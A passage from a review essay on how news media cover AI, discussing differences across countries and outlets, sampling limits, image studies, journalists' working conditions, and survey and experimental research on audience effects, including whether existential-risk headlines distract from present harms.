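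Differences within a country can be as large as those between countries. Among American outlets, discrimination and toxic content appeared in 36.1% of articles from right-biased sources and 24.9% of those from left-biased ones. That 11-point gap is slightly wider than the one between Israel and India, the highest and lowest of the six countries. Right-biased outlets complained that chatbots were skewed against conservatives, while left-biased outlets reported that mortgage algorithms discriminated against applicants of colour.

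### When a few newspapers stand for a country

If American outlets differ this much from one another, a comparison between countries depends heavily on which newspapers represent each country. Magalhães and Smit used a single paper for each of their three countries. Zai and colleagues paired a quality paper with a tabloid in each country, which is safer, but all four of their countries were Western.

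Regional labels can hide how narrow a sample is. *The Many Morals of AI* represents the Middle East with *The National* and *Gulf News*, both from the United Arab Emirates, and the Qatari broadcaster Al Jazeera's English service. In the six-country study by Allaham and colleagues, the only Middle Eastern country is Israel. For China, *The Many Morals of AI* uses two newspapers that most people there don't read: the *South China Morning Post*, based in Hong Kong, and *China Daily*, a state newspaper that publishes in English largely for foreigners.

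Both teams studied only English-language articles. In much of Asia, Africa and the Middle East, English-language outlets serve a particular readership, and Allaham and colleagues point out that the use of English often reflects ties to the former British Empire. They could also retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they had selected for the 27-country study, partly because of paywalls, so free websites are overrepresented in their results.

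Searching in local languages solves part of this, but even a perfect search can return articles about a concept with different associations. According to a book excerpt from the publisher Urbanomic, the Chinese term for AI, *rengong zhineng*, translates most faithfully as "humanmade intelligence" and lacks the English suggestion of something fake or alien. *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* (2024) similarly argues that the ideas attached to the term in the Global South may differ from those in English. Short search terms also return irrelevant articles. Piper and Pearman found that "AI" matched stories about Air India.

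Differences between press systems are the hardest to allow for. China's media are largely under state control, America's are strongly commercial, and Germany's combine commercial and partisan traditions. A positive article about medical AI in Beijing might follow government policy, while one in New York might follow a company's press release, and a coder would give both the same score. Comparing how newspapers in several countries covered the same event, such as the launch of DeepSeek-R1, would at least keep the subject constant.

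## Later reviews, and studies of images, journalists and audiences

Few studies still compare AI coverage across countries or regions. Sanguinetti (2025), in *The coverage of AI in the news media*, reviewed 55 articles and found only ten that do. His article is a scoping review, which uses a documented search and selection to map what a field has studied. It and other recent reviews show how far researchers have moved beyond the text of American and British newspapers since the 2023 review.

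### What the later reviews counted

In March 2025, Sanguinetti searched the academic databases Scopus and Web of Science for journal articles published since 2020. The title had to mention AI, and the abstract had to mention both news media and a term for representation, such as "frame" or "coverage". Ten articles he had already found through Google Scholar brought the total to 395. He removed 90 duplicates, screened the remaining 305 and kept 55.

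Of the 55 studies, 23 deal only with English-language media and 31 include the United States or the United Kingdom. The imbalance is still strong, but 24 studies include neither country, and 14 focus entirely on other places, such as Argentina, Turkey and South Korea. Progress on images has been much slower, with only four studies.

Sanguinetti agrees with the 2023 review that coverage is generally positive and economic in focus. He puts more weight on how coverage changed over time, reporting that it became more critical as AI spread after about 2015 and again after the launch of ChatGPT. He also thinks that rating coverage on a scale from positive to negative misses its main fault, which is that it speculates about wonderful or terrible futures and says too little about the present. Some of the studies he cites on the first months of ChatGPT found a more negative tone than the 2023 review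 suggests. British headlines tended to focus on sensational dangers, and Spanish newspapers were distrustful.

The agreement between the two reviews is weaker support than it looks, because they may draw on some of the same studies. More than a dozen of the studies Sanguinetti cites appeared between 2020 and 2022, early enough for the 2023 review to have covered them. One is the study of WeChat and the *People's Daily*, which shares two authors with the 2023 review. On the role of industry, however, he relies on journal articles, including studies of the Dutch and Austrian press, rather than on the British factsheet, which his search excluded because of its date and format.

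Schäfer also contributed to a later review, *All eyez on AI* (Kessler, Mahl and colleagues, 2025), which examined 35 articles on AI from the three leading journals of science communication. Only two of the articles predate 2020, and over 40% appeared in 2024. The largest group of authors worked in the United States, followed by Germany and the United Kingdom, so the Western bias appears here too. The review did not assess whether news coverage was favourable, so it cannot be used to check the 2023 finding on tone.

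Kessler and colleagues found that 71% of the articles they reviewed dealt with communication about AI, rather than communication with it or its impact on the wider system of science communication. They also counted the methods used, which matter for the question of effects. Only five articles used experiments, and few looked at the people who produce the communication.

A gap in a review can also result from how the reviewers searched, and some of the missing research exists elsewhere. Sanguinetti excluded studies of what journalists think of AI because he was looking for analyses of news content, and Kessler's team closely examined articles from only a few journals.

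### Are the pictures full of robots?

Campaigners and researchers often complain that the press illustrates AI with humanoid robots and other images from science fiction. The group Better Images of AI argues that such pictures encourage unrealistic expectations and hide the people responsible for the technology. If so, a carefully written article could still mislead readers through its illustration, and the text-based studies would miss this.

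Researchers tested the complaint on 818 images from six German newspapers and magazines, including *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, *Die Welt* and *Der Spiegel*. The images came from 589 print articles with AI in the headline or subtitle. Some articles were from 2019 and the rest from November 2022 to October 2023, roughly ChatGPT's first year.

The coders recorded each type of object in a picture, so a photograph of an engineer beside a robot counted under both people and robots. People made up 44% of the objects in 2019 and 45% in the later period. They were usually the protagonists of the article, often scientists or managers. The share of robots fell from 16% to 7%, while that of computers rose from 9% to 13%.

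This contradicts the claim that robots dominate the pictures, at least in these publications. But robots were still common among pictures meant to show what AI looks like, a group that excludes portraits of company founders, for example. Such pictures made up 37% of what the team coded in 2019 and 23% later, which would make robots about four in ten of them at first and three in ten afterwards. The robots also became more uniform, with 80% looking human in 2019 and 97% in the later period.

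An earlier comparison of news photographs in *The New York Times* and *China Daily* found much the same combination. People appeared in 72% of the images in the *Times* and 85% of those in *China Daily*, but pictures of AI itself typically showed a humanoid robot.

The German team also checked whether the pictures matched the technology in the articles. Robots illustrated only 8% of the articles on generative AI, systems that produce text or images. Robots appeared most often with articles on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its actions. The researchers considered this largely suitable because robotics uses the method. This standard is generous, because developers also use reinforcement learning to train chatbots and programs that play board games.

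German newspapers may be unusually restrained. Meinungsmonitor Künstliche Intelligenz had already found hardly any science fiction in the text of German coverage. By contrast, an automated analysis of images from AI Topics, a website that collects AI news, found that robots were the most common type of image and became more common between 2015 and 2019. Online editors who need a picture for every story may use more stock images than print editors, but neither team tested this.

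The German researchers also coded how each picture, its caption and the headline presented AI. The share that stressed opportunities fell from 27% to 22%, while the share that stressed risks barely changed, from 22% to 21%. A further 10% gave both equal weight in the later period. By 2023, these papers therefore stressed risks almost as often as opportunities. The remaining one-point difference means little, because the coders agreed least often about whether an article presented opportunities.

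### Why journalists cover AI as they do

Counting sources shows that industry is prominent in the news but doesn't explain why. In *News coverage of artificial intelligence reflects business and government hype*, Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge (2023) looked for an explanation by analysing Canadian newspaper coverage from 2012 to 2021 and interviewing journalists who had reported on AI. This allowed them to connect the articles with the conditions in which reporters wrote them.

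Canada's government launched a national AI strategy in 2017 and has committed more than a billion dollars to AI. In the team's view, the press reflected the hopes of business and government and gave critics too little space.

Their article *Freezing out* (2023) examines why established newspapers and broadcasters rarely convey the fierce arguments about AI among researchers and policymakers. According to Sanguinetti, the team argues that journalists belong to an ecosystem with a small group of industry experts and institutions, and that together they "freeze" debate on the most contentious aspects of AI.

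Coverage in such an ecosystem can be uncritical without anyone suppressing anything. Suppose a reporter with an evening deadline for a story about a new AI laboratory calls a professor who was clear and helpful last time. The professor's institute receives money under the national strategy. The reporter may write an accurate article but probably won't ask whether the strategy is a good idea. If that is how the process works, quoting more academics would not necessarily make coverage more critical, even though studies of sources usually count academics separately from industry.

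The explanation is more specific than the general charge that reporters repeat press releases, and evidence from newsrooms supports it. How far it applies beyond Canada is less certain, because a few institutions and a government programme were so closely involved there. Journalists' accounts of their own work are also limited, since reporters can describe their deadlines and contacts but may not notice the questions that nobody around them asks. The period studied ends before the release of ChatGPT, after which reporters in every department had a reason to write about AI.

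Chinese journalists approached by the three-country project had declined interviews, but Kuai (2026) has since conducted in-depth interviews with 18 journalists from a range of Chinese news organisations for *Navigating the AI Hype*. They mostly described AI as a practical tool for the newsroom, in contrast to the grand national visions in Chinese coverage. However, what journalists tell an interviewer about their tools may differ from what they publish about the technology.

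The special issue introduced by *AI Hype in Journalism* includes Kuai's interviews, a study from inside the Associated Press's AI initiative and an analysis of how media unions have responded to generative AI. In all three, journalists are potential users of AI, or workers whose jobs it may change, as well as reporters. Earlier researchers who studied industry sources had little reason to consider these other roles.

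### What the news does to its audience

Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, gathered 251 studies of public attitudes to AI published since 2011. Nearly 60% used surveys, and 12.4% used survey experiments, in which researchers randomly assign people to different versions of a survey. Only 3.2% analysed news media. Research on what the press publishes has therefore developed largely separately from research on what the public believes. Sanguinetti finds the same gap starting from research on the media.

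Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues surveyed a nationally representative online panel in the United States for *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*. People who followed technology news were more likely than others to describe AI in terms of social progress, but also more likely to describe it as a "Pandora's box", a source of uncontrollable harm. Use of technology news also predicted how support for AI changed.

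Following the same people over time is better than asking them once, because it shows that opinions changed after the researchers measured news use. But it does not show that the news changed them. Someone who enjoys gadgets may read technology news and also come to like AI after trying a new product. *Artists or art thieves?* (Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues, 2024), a separate survey of 1,035 Americans, found that watching science fiction and following technology news both predicted attitudes to AI image generators. A correlation with news use may therefore partly reflect a person's other interests.

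*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* (2025), a US survey study, found that people's media habits and political ideology predicted their views of AI much less well than their views of climate science. Respondents viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, chiefly because they thought AI research was causing unintended consequences. The researchers note that this concern matches the media's growing attention to danger, but they leave it to future studies to test whether the relationship is causal.

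Experiments can test that because participants are randomly assigned what they read. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) gave some respondents a sentence about AI solving the world's problems and others a sentence about it possibly ending humanity. Some respondents also saw pictures of virtual assistants, personal robots or menacing AIs from films. Support for developing AI was 59% among those who read the hopeful sentence, 55% among those who read the frightening one and 58% among those who read neither.

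The pictures had no effect on their own, but they changed the effect of the text. This experiment is the most direct evidence here, and it gives little reason to fear that a sinister robot beside an article turns readers against AI. Because it measured support rather than understanding, it does not show whether such a picture gives readers a false idea of how the technology works.

Longer texts seem to have more influence. In May 2024, another team gave Americans mock news articles of about 400 words on AI's benefits or its risks, covering subjects such as health care, education and public safety. Compared with a control group, readers of the favourable article rated AI's expected effects an average of 0.40 points higher on a seven-point scale, while readers of the unfavourable one rated them 0.80 points lower. The unfavourable article also increased support for federal regulation, but the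 favourable one did not reduce it.

These effects are probably larger than those of an ordinary news story. Each article contained several one-sided arguments, and respondents answered the questions after reading it. Outside an experiment, people skip articles, forget them and read others that make opposing arguments. The researchers also removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on the article. The control group faced no such test, so the study compared more patient readers with a less selected group.

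### Do stories about extinction distract from present harms?

Critics of AI coverage often argue that stories about human extinction draw attention away from harms that AI is already causing, such as discrimination and misinformation. Counting such stories cannot settle whether they have this effect. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim in three experiments with a total of 10,800 participants, most of them American and the rest British.

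They took real headlines and opening lines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of *The New York Times*, so that the groups would differ only in the content they read. Each participant saw five items about either existential risks, immediate risks or benefits, while a control group saw none. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were or how much those outcomes would matter. In the third and largest experiment, they rated all three.

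Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall. In the second experiment, participants who read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which gave the critics some support, but this effect disappeared in the third experiment, with 4,800 new participants. People generally considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

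Hoes and Gilardi have good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make readers worry less about AI's other harms. They did not test the effect of months of coverage, or of an editor with space for only one AI story choosing one about extinction over one about a biased benefits system.

The experiments also did not test effects on institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that they are evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether talk of future catastrophe affects funding, regulation or the choice of experts. A government could set up an office for catastrophic risks and neglect discrimination even if voters remained worried about both.
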